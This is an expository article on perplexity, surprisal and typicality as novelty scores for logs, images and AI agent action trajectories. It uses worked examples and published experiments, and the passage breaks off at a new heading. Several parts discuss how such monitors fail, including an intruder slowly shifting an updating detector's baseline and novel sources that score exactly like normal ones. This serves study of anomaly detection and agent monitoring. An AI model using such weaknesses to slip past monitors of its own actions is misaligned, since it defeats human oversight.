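# Perplexity and Likelihood as Novelty Scores for Text, Plans and Action Sequences

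## How a sequence model scores text and actions

Novelty detection means identifying inputs that are unlike the data a system learned from. A security team wants to know when a log entry differs from ordinary traffic, and the operator of an AI agent may want to know when the agent's plan is unlike any that people have checked. Sequence models, of which language models are the best-known kind, provide a candidate measure of novelty for text and anything that can be written as text. A sequence model gives each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word, or a coded action) a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear gives a probability for the whole sequence. Some researchers treat a low probability as a sign of novelty. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, flag improbable entries in security logs as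 possible attacks. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) applies the same kind of score to the abstracts of scientific papers to measure how surprising the research is.

### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

The chain rule of probability connects the prediction of single tokens with the probability of a whole sequence. For a sequence x of n tokens,

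P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact, but the model only approximates each factor. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with the simplest kind of model, the n-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting and uses only a small, fixed number of preceding words. A large language model computes probabilities with a neural network and can use thousands of preceding tokens.

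A long product of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the sequence:

log P(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign reversed, −log P, for one token or for a whole sequence. (Statisticians know it better as the log score, according to *When lookout sees crackle* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection.) With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

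perplexity(x) = exp(−log P(x) / n) = P(x)^(−1/n)

Dividing by n puts sequences of different lengths on a common scale, at least roughly.

Take a sequence of five tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal (nats) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
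| 3 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 2.303 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 5.298 |

The product of the five probabilities is 0.005, and −log 0.005 is 5.298 nats, the figure at the bottom of the last column. The average is 5.298 / 5 = 1.060 nats per token, and the perplexity is exp(1.060), or about 2.89. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a guide for newcomers, calculates perplexity the same way, by summing −log p over every token, dividing by the number of tokens and exponentiating the result.

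A perplexity of 2.89 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.89 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible value is 1. Because perplexity is an average, it doesn't show which tokens contributed most of the surprisal. In the table, the fourth token accounts for 43% of the total surprisal, but five tokens with a probability of 0.347 each would produce the same perplexity.

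A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, so anyone who calls a text improbable needs to name the model. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same 1.5-million-word test set with each. The perplexity was 962 for the model that uses no context, 170 for the one that uses the previous word, and 109 for the one that uses the previous two words.

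### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Surprisal is defined for a single sequence, but three related quantities describe whole distributions. Here p is the source of the sequences and q is a model of that source.

Entropy is the average surprisal of sequences that come from p when p itself does the scoring:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when the sequences still come from p but q does the scoring:

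H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from p, which equals the gap between cross-entropy and entropy and is never negative:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a race of eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the remaining four, 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits. A model that rates all eight horses equally assigns 3 bits to every result, so its cross-entropy is 3 bits and its KL divergence from the true odds is 1 bit. One of the four outsiders wins about one race in sixteen, with a surprisal of 6 bits under the correct odds. A normal source produces such improbable results, so a novelty detector that reacts to them will raise false alarms even when its model is perfect.

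As a sequence gets longer, its average surprisal per token approaches the per-token cross-entropy, provided that the source is stationary and ergodic (roughly, its statistics do not change over time and one long sample is representative of the source). This result is also the basis for the typical set, the set of sequences whose surprisal is close to the entropy. Natural language is not stationary, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so the result is only approximate for real text.

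### From a score to a detector

A novelty score is any number meant to be higher for inputs unlike the reference data. To turn one into a detector, someone has to collect reference data, fit a model to it and pick a threshold. Otsu and colleagues train their model on benign log entries only. For a new entry x and a summary c of the recent log history, they compute the perplexity of x given c and flag the entry if

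perplexity(x | c) > τ

where τ is the threshold. They state the assumption openly: attacks change the vocabulary, the syntax and the order of log entries, so a model trained on normal logs should find attack entries harder to predict.

Fournier, Aloise and Costa (2023), in *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces*, tested the same idea on a web server. For reference data, they recorded the system calls, or calls that programs make to the operating system, during about a million web requests under normal load. A typical request produced about 1,100 system calls. They used further normal requests as in-distribution test data, meaning data from the same source. For out-of-distribution data, they disturbed the server in six ways, including overloading the processor, disabling a cache and switching off encryption.

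Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives (normal items that the detector flags) but more misses. Fournier and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each disturbance, using validation examples of that disturbance. This is convenient for comparing models, but someone trying to detect an unknown kind of novelty has no such examples. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) suggests setting the threshold so that about 5% of normal test items exceed it, which requires only normal data. The client in the web-server experiment sent 1,000 requests a second, so a 5% false-positive rate would still mean 50 false alarms every second.

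Researchers often sidestep the threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold moves. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives the more useful definition:

AUROC = probability that a random novel item scores higher than a random normal item

Suppose three normal texts have perplexities of 2.1, 2.9 and 4.0 and two novel ones have 3.5 and 6.0. The novel text has the higher perplexity in five of the six possible pairs of a novel and a normal text, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that novel texts tend to score lower than normal ones. When Fournier and colleagues overloaded the processor, a 4-gram model, which predicts each call from the three before it, reached an AUROC of only 0.9% because it gave disturbed requests lower novelty scores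 than normal ones in nearly every pair. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, reached 98.5% on the same requests. Reversing the 4-gram score would detect overloaded processors very well, but one would know to reverse it only after seeing which requests were disturbed.

### Writing actions as tokens

None of this arithmetic depends on the tokens being words. In the web-server experiment they are the names of system calls, such as "read" or "write", together with details like the process that made the call and the time since the last one. For an AI agent the record of actions and of what the agent observed after each, its trajectory, is usually text already. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format named harmony, which fixes how a tool call looks as a string. A call that asks a weather tool about San Francisco consists of these pieces in this order:

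| Piece | Token |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | 200006 |
| assistant | ordinary text |
| Marker that opens the channel field | 200005 |
| commentary to=functions.get_current_weather | ordinary text |
| Marker that announces a data type | 200003 |
| json | ordinary text |
| Marker between header and content | 200008 |
| {"location":"San Francisco"} | ordinary text |
| Marker that ends the message and requests the call | 200012 |

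The tool's answer, {"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}, follows as another message with its own markers. The whole trajectory is then one long sequence of token numbers, so the chain rule applies to it as it does to any other text.

A trajectory's score depends on which tokens are counted. Its total surprisal includes both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, so an unusual weather report raises the total just as a strange tool call does. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a page in the documentation for the testing software Inspect, describes one scorer that averages over every token in the input and another that scores only the last stretch of text, given everything before it. The second is better suited to measuring whether a particular action was unexpected. The documentation also recommends using raw text because role markers distort the scores, but this is hard to do with action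 records, where the markers are part of the record. A model trained on the format should predict most of the markers with near certainty, which lowers the average surprisal without making the action any more ordinary.

### What "unusual" can mean

*When lookout sees crackle* notes that no definition of an anomaly is broadly accepted, and quotes two classic ones. Under the first, from 1978, an anomaly is an observation that is inconsistent with the rest of the data. Under the second, from 1980, it is an observation that deviates enough to arouse suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. Much of the disagreement about likelihood as a novelty score comes from switching between three meanings of "unusual".

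The simplest meaning of "unusual" is rare in the reference data, which we can measure by counting. But Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small to give good counts of whole sentences, because people keep inventing new ones. By this standard, almost every long sentence is unusual, and so is almost every long trajectory.

A fitted model also assigns probability to sequences missing from its training data, so a sequence's improbability under the model differs from its rarity in that data. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". Counting alone gives the phrase zero probability, and therefore infinite surprisal, although it is good English. Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability from frequent sequences to unseen ones, and the modeler chooses how much to move. In a small corpus of restaurant queries, the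 simplest smoothing method cut the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. This raises the surprisal of "to" in a very common phrase from 0.42 to 1.35 nats without any change to the corpus.

Users of a detector generally want to find cases that differ from normal ones in a way that matters to them. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) illustrates the distinctions with horses as the normal class. A zebra is an anomaly. A Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a horse. A newly developed breed is a novelty, which extends the normal class. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) adds that the difference can lie in surface features, such as a cut in the texture of a carpet, or in meaning, and that the two can conflict. In its example, a white cat is closer to a dog than to other cats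 when one compares pixels. Fournier and colleagues make a similar point about servers, where new users and rare queries are new but entirely normal. A perplexity threshold cannot separate these cases from intrusions, and they argue that most published "anomaly detectors" are novelty detectors that need a further step to tell harmless from harmful.

A better model does not necessarily bring the second meaning closer to the third. When Fournier and colleagues enlarged their Transformer from two layers to six and widened it, its cross-entropy on normal requests fell from 0.907 to 0.719, a clear improvement in prediction. But the larger models detected novelty poorly because they gave high likelihood to the disturbed requests too.

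Researchers interpret these scores in four ways. The most direct is to treat improbable sequences as novel and flag any whose surprisal exceeds a threshold. Others hold that a sequence can also be suspiciously probable, and would accept only those whose log-probability falls within an interval. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) discusses this rule alongside the one-sided threshold. A third group considers a single model's probability uninformative and uses the likelihood ratio instead, which is the probability of the sequence under one model divided by its probability under another. The most skeptical position is that likelihood measures the wrong thing, and that a detector should use some other property of the text or plan.

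## The case for treating improbable sequences as novel

A model's probabilities must add up to 1. Training raises the probability of normal sequences, which leaves less for all others, so sequences that depart from the normal pattern should be improbable. Fournier and colleagues treat this as true almost by definition, because novel behavior differs from past behavior and a model of past behavior will therefore give it a low likelihood. The method is attractive in practice because it requires no examples of what it is supposed to detect. Someone who can record a server's normal behavior can train the model, and the same score should then react to an intrusion, a failing disk or a software update. The method appeals for similar reasons to people who screen prompts, training data or the action records of employees and AI agents.

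### From guessing letters to monitoring programs

The idea that ordinary sequences are predictable is older than intrusion detection. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, including spaces. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. In a second test, which allowed repeated guesses, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters, and only eight characters took more than five guesses. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when long-range patterns are taken into account, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

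With 26 letters and a space there are about 2⁴⁷⁵ possible strings of 100 characters, but at one bit per character only about 2¹⁰⁰ of them are typical English. Almost every possible string is therefore very improbable, as the argument requires. But Shannon also found that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally harder to guess, so a poem can be less predictable than a novel and still be normal English.

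Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, brought the idea to computer security with a model that has no probabilities at all. Some detectors of the time searched for known attack patterns, and most of those that looked for unusual behavior built profiles of individual users. Forrest and colleagues instead recorded the system calls of sendmail, a Unix mail program, and listed which calls follow which at distances of one, two, three and so on. In a new recording, any pair missing from the list counts as a mismatch. Suppose that the normal sequence is

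open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

and the list covers distances up to three. If the fourth call changes to "open", 4 of the 18 pairs are mismatches, or 22%.

The list came from 112 test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs. It covers an estimated one in two million of the possible patterns of six calls. Other programs differed clearly from sendmail, with roughly 5% to 32% mismatches. Attacks were harder to separate. With a window of six calls, an attack that gave a local user full control of the machine produced 4.1% mismatches, and one that let a remote user modify files produced 0.3%. Two mail accounts forwarding messages to each other in a loop, which is a nuisance but not an attack, produced 1.8%, six times the rate of the remote attack.

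Forrest and colleagues suggested using expected frequencies as a possible next step. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), tried frequency methods along with learned rules and hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state determines which calls are likely. They say that treating rare sequences as suspicious is central to the frequency methods, but conclude that methods weaker than hidden Markov models are probably sufficient for this problem. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) later used neural networks to flag a sequence when its average surprisal exceeds a threshold, which is a perplexity threshold on a logarithmic scale. It states the assumption that abnormal calls will have significantly lower probabilities than normal ones.

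### A web server under six disturbances

The web-server experiment by Fournier and colleagues is a much larger test of the same assumption. Their full dataset contains over 2 million requests, with separate validation and test sets for normal operation and for each disturbance. They scored requests by perplexity to allow for differences in length.

They compared the 4-gram model with three neural networks: the LSTM, a Transformer that can use all the earlier calls in a request, and a Longformer, a variant that needs less computation and uses mostly recent calls. The neural results are averages over five training runs.

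| Disturbance | 4-gram AUROC | LSTM AUROC | Transformer AUROC | Longformer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection limit cut from 150 to 25 | 51.5% | 79.9% | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| Processor overloaded | 0.9% | 98.5% | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| Heavy logging to disk | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Script cache disabled | 65.2% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Socket reuse disabled | 22.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
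| Encryption disabled | 50.5% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The neural results are good evidence for the view, at least on this server. Heavy logging is an easy case because even a simple count of calls would reveal it. The two most common calls are "recvfrom" and "read" in the training data, but "write" and "getpid" under heavy logging. A more controlled test inserted delays of between a microsecond and a millisecond at random points in a normal request. Average perplexity rose in every case, and it rose more with longer delays. Nothing else about the request changed in this test, whereas the requests in the table also differ in other ways, such as length. Those from the overloaded server contain 1,914 calls on average, compared with 1,109 in normal ones.

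The 4-gram column shows how badly the assumption can fail. Its ranking is almost completely reversed for the overloaded processor and mostly reversed when the server cannot reuse sockets. This may be because Fournier and colleagues count every system call the server makes between a request's start and end as part of that request, even calls by unrelated processes. An overloaded request takes about 13.6 milliseconds instead of 1.7, so it includes many more of these background calls. If short runs of them are easy to predict, they lower the request's perplexity. The Longformer results fit this explanation, since that model predicted the next call correctly more often on overloaded requests (74.4%) than on normal ones (70.8%).

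The F-scores do not show the reversal. An F-score combines the share of flagged items that are novel (precision) with the share of novel items that the detector flags (recall). On three of the disturbances, the 4-gram model has an F-score of 66.7%. Half of the test requests in those comparisons are novel, so a detector that flags every request would get the same score. On the overloaded processor, where 36% of the test requests are novel, the model scores 53.2%, which is also what flagging every request would give.

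The experiment also relied on examples of novelty more than it should have needed to if the argument is right. Fournier and colleagues tuned the thresholds on each disturbance, which affected only the F-scores. But they also left the larger networks out of their results because those networks detected the disturbances poorly, so knowledge of the novelties influenced the AUROC figures too. Someone with only normal data would have had no reason to prefer the smaller networks, and would probably have picked a larger one for its better predictions.

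### Why better prediction can mean worse detection

Fournier and colleagues report no AUROC for the larger networks, but the smaller ones in the table show a similar mismatch between prediction and detection. The LSTM predicts normal requests better than the Transformer, with a cross-entropy of 0.720 against 0.907, but it detects the six disturbances less well, with an average AUROC of 94.8% against 98.6%.

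Training minimizes the surprisal of normal sequences but does not directly constrain the surprisal of others. A network that learns how web requests proceed in general will also predict many of the calls in a disturbed request, so detection depends on how much worse its predictions become. Without encryption, the cross-entropy rises by 0.59 for the Transformer but only by 0.19 for the LSTM, and the Transformer detects this disturbance better. When the processor is overloaded, the average rise is nearly the same for both networks (0.25 and 0.24), but the LSTM has the higher AUROC. The spread of the scores must matter as well, because a rise in the average is of little use if normal requests already vary by as much.

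*AnoLLM* (Tsai, Teng and colleagues, 2025) also compares model sizes. It turns each row of a table into text such as "user id is 1, transaction value is 0.2", fine-tunes a language model on normal rows, and uses a new row's surprisal as its anomaly score. Since the columns have no natural order, it averages the score over 21 random orders. On six datasets with mixed types of data, the 360-million-parameter version reached an average AUROC of 81.0%, compared with 74.6% for the best of twelve other methods.

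| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, six mixed datasets | AUROC, 30 mostly numerical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 80.3% | 88.4% |
| 360 million | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 81.2% | 86.1% |

Larger models did almost no better on the mixed datasets and slightly worse on the numerical ones. The comparison is imperfect because Tsai and colleagues lacked the memory to fully fine-tune the largest model, so they trained a small set of added weights instead. They suspect that the extra knowledge in larger models has little to do with the tables. Together, the two papers show that one can't choose a detector by its perplexity on normal data, which is the only measure available to someone with no examples of novelty. They don't show that better predictors are generally worse detectors.

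### Parole hearings and vehicle logs

In the server experiment, a novelty was anything the researchers had done to the server. People reading documents are usually looking for something narrower. California's parole board holds thousands of hearings a year, each with a transcript of about 150 pages, and in practice reviewers read only those in which the board grants parole. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Parole Hearings using Language Models*, Todd, Voss and Hong (2020) wanted to direct reviewers to passages that suggest a procedural problem. In one of their examples, a commissioner asks a prisoner whether he is a "smart ass".

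Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 27,577 transcripts. Used alone, a general language model like GPT-2 mostly picks out typos and ungrammatical sentences, which are common in transcribed speech and don't interest a reviewer. For the test, students marked 179 passages with anomalous language in 315 other transcripts, and an experienced parole attorney confirmed 68 of the passages as procedural anomalies. A reviewer who reads the 20 highest-perplexity passages in each transcript would find 23.5% of the confirmed anomalies, and one who reads 50 would find 57.3%.

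The average transcript has 105 passages, so a reviewer who picks 20 at random should find about 19% of the cases, and one who picks 50 should find about 48%. Perplexity under the fine-tuned model is only slightly better than chance. Todd and colleagues did better by subtracting a scaled perplexity from the original GPT-2, which raised the shares found to 27.9% and 67.6%. But the test favors any language model, because the students looked only for anomalies that show in the wording, and a commissioner can break the rules in ordinary language.

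Machine logs suit the method better because they contain fewer harmless irregularities. In *Good Enough to Learn*, Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie (2025) studied the messages that a car's electronic control units send over its internal network. Many of these messages repeat at fixed intervals, so a late or missing one breaks a regular pattern. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict the logs, then moved messages to later positions to imitate delays. Perplexity rose both where a message was missing and where it reappeared.

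This part of the study supports the simple view, but the final detector also learned from known anomalies. The training logs contained both known and unidentified anomalies, so Bogdan and colleagues added a second stage of training that makes the model less certain about tokens in the known ones. The resulting detector found 60% of the anomalous log lines, and 90% of the lines it flagged were labeled anomalous. When the researchers counted runs of consecutive anomalies instead of single lines, both figures were 81%. The labels come from a rule-based system that the researchers consider unreliable, so some apparent false alarms may be real faults.

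### The assumptions behind the threshold

For long sequences, the argument that probabilities must add up to 1 depends on a further assumption, that the model spreads the probability left over from normal sequences thinly over the novel sequences that actually occur. Suppose a model gives normal requests a total probability of 99.9999%, which leaves one in a million for everything else. With a cross-entropy of 0.72 per call and about 1,100 calls, a typical normal request has a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰ under the LSTM. A novel request could receive a minute fraction of the remaining one in a million and still be far more probable than a typical normal request.

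A threshold on rarity is the right choice if novelties are equally likely to take any form. Warrender and colleagues describe an older proposal by Helman and Bhangoo to rank short sequences by comparing their frequency in normal recordings with their expected frequency in intrusions. Nobody knows the second frequency in advance, and the simplest option is to assume that intrusions produce all sequences equally often. The ranking then depends only on how rare a sequence is in normal data. An overloaded web server doesn't fit this assumption, because it still makes mostly familiar calls in mostly familiar orders.

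The novelty also has to change something the tokens record. Forrest and colleagues left out timing and the parameters of system calls. They expected to miss an intruder who seizes a file before the program restricts access to it, since the program may keep making its normal calls. Fournier and colleagues include the time between calls, so their model could react to small delays. But better records don't help if the novel cases still look ordinary in them. On a set of vehicle-insurance records, none of the methods Tsai and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 57%.

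Finally, the reference data has to cover normal behavior and contain little else. Normal variation missing from the data causes false alarms, and anomalies in the data lead the model to assign similar anomalies a higher probability. Normal behavior also changes over time, so Fournier and colleagues recommend updating the model continuously. Warrender and colleagues warn that an intruder could exploit such updates to gradually shift what the detector treats as normal toward the pattern of an attack.

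## The case that a sequence can be too probable to be normal

A one-sided detector flags a sequence only if its surprisal is above a threshold, so it catches only sequences that are less probable than usual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone reports 100 heads in 100 flips, most people will suspect a different coin or a false report. But heads is the likelier result of every flip, so 100 heads is the most probable sequence, and the detector ranks it as the least novel. A two-sided detector flags any sequence whose surprisal is far above or far below the usual value.

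### A hundred flips of a biased coin

Under the correct model of this coin, a head has a surprisal of −log 0.6 = 0.511 nats, and a tail has −log 0.4 = 0.916 nats. The coin's entropy is the average surprisal, 0.6 · 0.511 + 0.4 · 0.916 = 0.673 nats per flip, so 100 flips have an expected surprisal of 67.3 nats. The standard deviation of the surprisal is (0.916 − 0.511) · √(0.6 · 0.4) = 0.199 nats for one flip and ten times that, about 2 nats, for 100 flips.

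| Sequence | Log-probability (nats) | Distance from the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | −51.1 | 8.2 standard deviations too probable |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | −67.3 | 0 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | −71.4 | 2.0 standard deviations too improbable |
| 100 tails | −91.6 | 12.2 standard deviations too improbable |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 100 tosses with 60 heads. But 100 heads almost never happens, because it is only one sequence, while about 1.4 · 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads. About 97% of attempts produce between 50 and 70 heads.

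Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the same coin to introduce the typical set. For sequences of n tokens from a source with entropy H per token, the typical set contains every sequence x that satisfies

H − ε < −log P(x) / n < H + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The theorem behind it, the asymptotic equipartition property, is the convergence of average surprisal described earlier: a long sequence from a stationary and ergodic source almost certainly belongs to the typical set. The set has roughly e^(nH) members, each with a probability of roughly e^(−nH), hence "equipartition". The most probable sequence of all often lies outside it.

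The argument works only for long sequences. The gap between the surprisal of all heads and the expected surprisal grows in proportion to the number of flips, n, but the standard deviation grows only with √n. For this coin, all heads therefore lies about 0.82 · √n standard deviations from the average. With ten flips that is only 2.6 standard deviations, and ten heads in a row turns up about once in 165 attempts.

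### House numbers in a model of photographs

Trained models can behave similarly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the image model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score unseen photographs from the same collection and pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Each score is an image's surprisal in bits, divided by the number of values in the image.

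| Images | Average surprisal (bits per value) |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | 3.386 |
| Unseen photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so the average house number's surprisal is about 3,300 bits lower than the average unseen photograph's. Glow also assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing after training on pictures of clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts text. However, a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher probability to photographs. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the reversal occurs particularly when the new data is simpler than the training data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive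 Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow's likelihood on photographs and house numbers, which means that a score treating only low likelihood as novel ranks about 94% of the pairs wrongly.

Yet samples from the model of photographs never look anything like house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that house numbers are to this model what 100 heads are to the coin. The paper draws a comparison with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions. The density is highest at the center, but with d independent dimensions of unit variance, nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. In 3,072 dimensions that distance is about 55, so a point near the center has a very high density but is unlike any sample.

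Their test works on batches of M images. The entropy estimate is the average surprisal of the training images. To set the tolerance, they drew 50 random batches of size M from normal images held out of training, measured how far each batch's average surprisal was from the entropy estimate, and took the 99th percentile of those distances. A new batch counts as out-of-distribution if its distance exceeds the tolerance. The results below are for Glow.

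| Training images | New images | Flagged, batches of 2 | Flagged, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers | 42% | 100% |
| House numbers | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 98% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% |
| Clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% |

The test flagged no more than 2% of normal batches in these cases. It can also be used without knowing in advance whether novel items will score too high or too low. A two-sided threshold should therefore catch most of the overloaded web-server requests that the 4-gram model ranked as less novel than normal ones.

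But someone who monitors texts or plans usually has to judge them one at a time, and the results for batches of two are much weaker than those for ten. The many tokens in a long text act somewhat like a batch, but the test still missed most pairs of house-number images, even though each image contains 3,072 values.

The test fails altogether when normal and novel items have the same spread of surprisal. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, compared with 5% of normal batches.

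### Sixty heads followed by forty tails

The coin is a cleaner example of this failure. Suppose the first 60 flips are all heads and the last 40 all tails. The log-probability is −67.3 nats, exactly the expected value, so the sequence passes the two-sided test. Hardly anyone would accept it as the result of 100 ordinary flips. Every sequence with 60 heads has the same probability under this model, so no test based only on the total log-probability can tell them apart.

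The sequence's overall score looks normal partly because opposite deviations cancel. The first 60 flips are 6.3 standard deviations too probable and the last 40 are 7.7 too improbable. Scoring the two stretches separately would reveal both deviations. So would counting the switches between heads and tails, since an ordinary sequence has about 48 and this one has one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general test for images. The test uses a learned function that turns normal images into white noise, meaning values with no remaining pattern, and flags an image if the function's output isn't white noise.

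Each of these tests also fails in some cases. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for practically any score of a single item, there are novel sources on which it does no better than guessing, even when it uses the true distribution of normal data. For surprisal, one such source is 100 flips of the coin, rearranged so that all the heads come first. These sequences have exactly the same distribution of surprisal as ordinary ones, so both the one-sided and the two-sided test have an AUROC of 50%. Any detector therefore depends on some assumption about which novelties matter.

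### Comparing a token with its context

In text, the expected surprisal changes from one token to the next. After "New York" in an address, the next word may be nearly certain, while "My name is" has many reasonable continuations. Meister and colleagues therefore compare the surprisal of each token with the entropy of the model's distribution at that point. A sequence is locally typical if the gap is smaller than ε for every token. This rules out a text in which very predictable words in one half offset a grammatical error in the other.

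Suppose a slot in a sentence can hold any of 1,000 equally likely names. Whichever name appears has a surprisal of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which would seem anomalous against a fixed threshold. The entropy of the slot is also 6.9 nats, so the gap between surprisal and entropy is zero and the name is not unusual.

Meister and colleagues developed the idea for generating text. At each step, locally typical sampling ranks the possible tokens by the size of this gap, keeps those with the smallest gaps until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and samples among them. It can therefore reject a token for being too probable. They proposed the method because human writers seem to avoid words that carry very much or very little information, whereas the most probable outputs of a language model are often dull, repetitive or empty.

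As evidence, they scored human text from three generation tasks with models trained for those tasks. The gaps form a sharp peak around zero. Any model that fits the text well should have an average gap of zero, so the narrowness of the peak is stronger evidence than its location. The generation experiments add little evidence. Human stories received an average rating of 4.12, compared with 4.13 or 4.15 for stories from locally typical sampling, depending on the setting, and between 4.09 and 4.13 for stories from other methods.

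The per-token rule also has a weakness as a detector, which the coin example illustrates. A head has a surprisal 0.16 nats below the entropy, and a tail 0.24 nats above it. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore rejects every sequence, a tolerance of 0.3 accepts every sequence, and a tolerance of 0.2 accepts only the sequence of 100 heads. No single head is suspicious, but the small deviations add up over many heads. One could instead keep the sign of each gap and add the gaps over a stretch of tokens. The total is −16.2 nats for 100 heads. For the sorted sequence, it is −9.7 nats over the run of heads and +9.7 over the run of tails.

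Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, start from the same problem but arrive at a different measure. They point out that every deal in the card game bridge is extremely improbable, although some deal has to occur. Their oddballness score for a token with probability pᵢ adds up the amounts by which other tokens are more probable:

oddballness(i) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, their scores are 0, 0.45 and 0.85. The two measures agree about the slot with 1,000 names but can disagree sharply elsewhere.

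| Possible tokens | Token that appears | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Oddballness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 0.001 each | Any of them | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 |
| One at 0.999, one at 0.001 | The rare one | 6.91 | 0.01 | 0.998 |
| One at 0.4, 600 at 0.001 each | One of the 600 | 6.91 | 4.51 | 0.399 |
| One at 0.4, 600 at 0.001 each | The one at 0.4 | 0.92 | 4.51 | 0 |

Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and 600 others have probability 0.001 each. Under local typicality, the likeliest token is the most unusual choice because its surprisal is furthest from the entropy. Under oddballness, the most probable token always scores zero, so the measure cannot flag anything for being too probable, and 100 heads would still pass. Oddballness does improve on a simple rarity threshold, because it allows for positions where something improbable has to happen.

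Graliński and colleagues tested the score on grammatical errors in essays by language learners, with thresholds tuned on labeled examples. They report F0.5, which gives more weight to precision than to recall. With the largest GPT-2 model, oddballness reached 40.5% on English essays, compared with 38.9% for raw probability. With a larger model, Mistral 7B, the gain was bigger on Czech (46.6% against 41.9%) and German (36.7% against 31.4%). Systems trained specifically to find errors do far better, up to 73% on the English essays. The best oddballness threshold varied only from 0.79 to 0.95 between the multilingual datasets, while the best probability threshold varied by a factor of 50, so someone without labeled errors would have a better chance of guessing a usable oddballness threshold.

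### Typicality or model error

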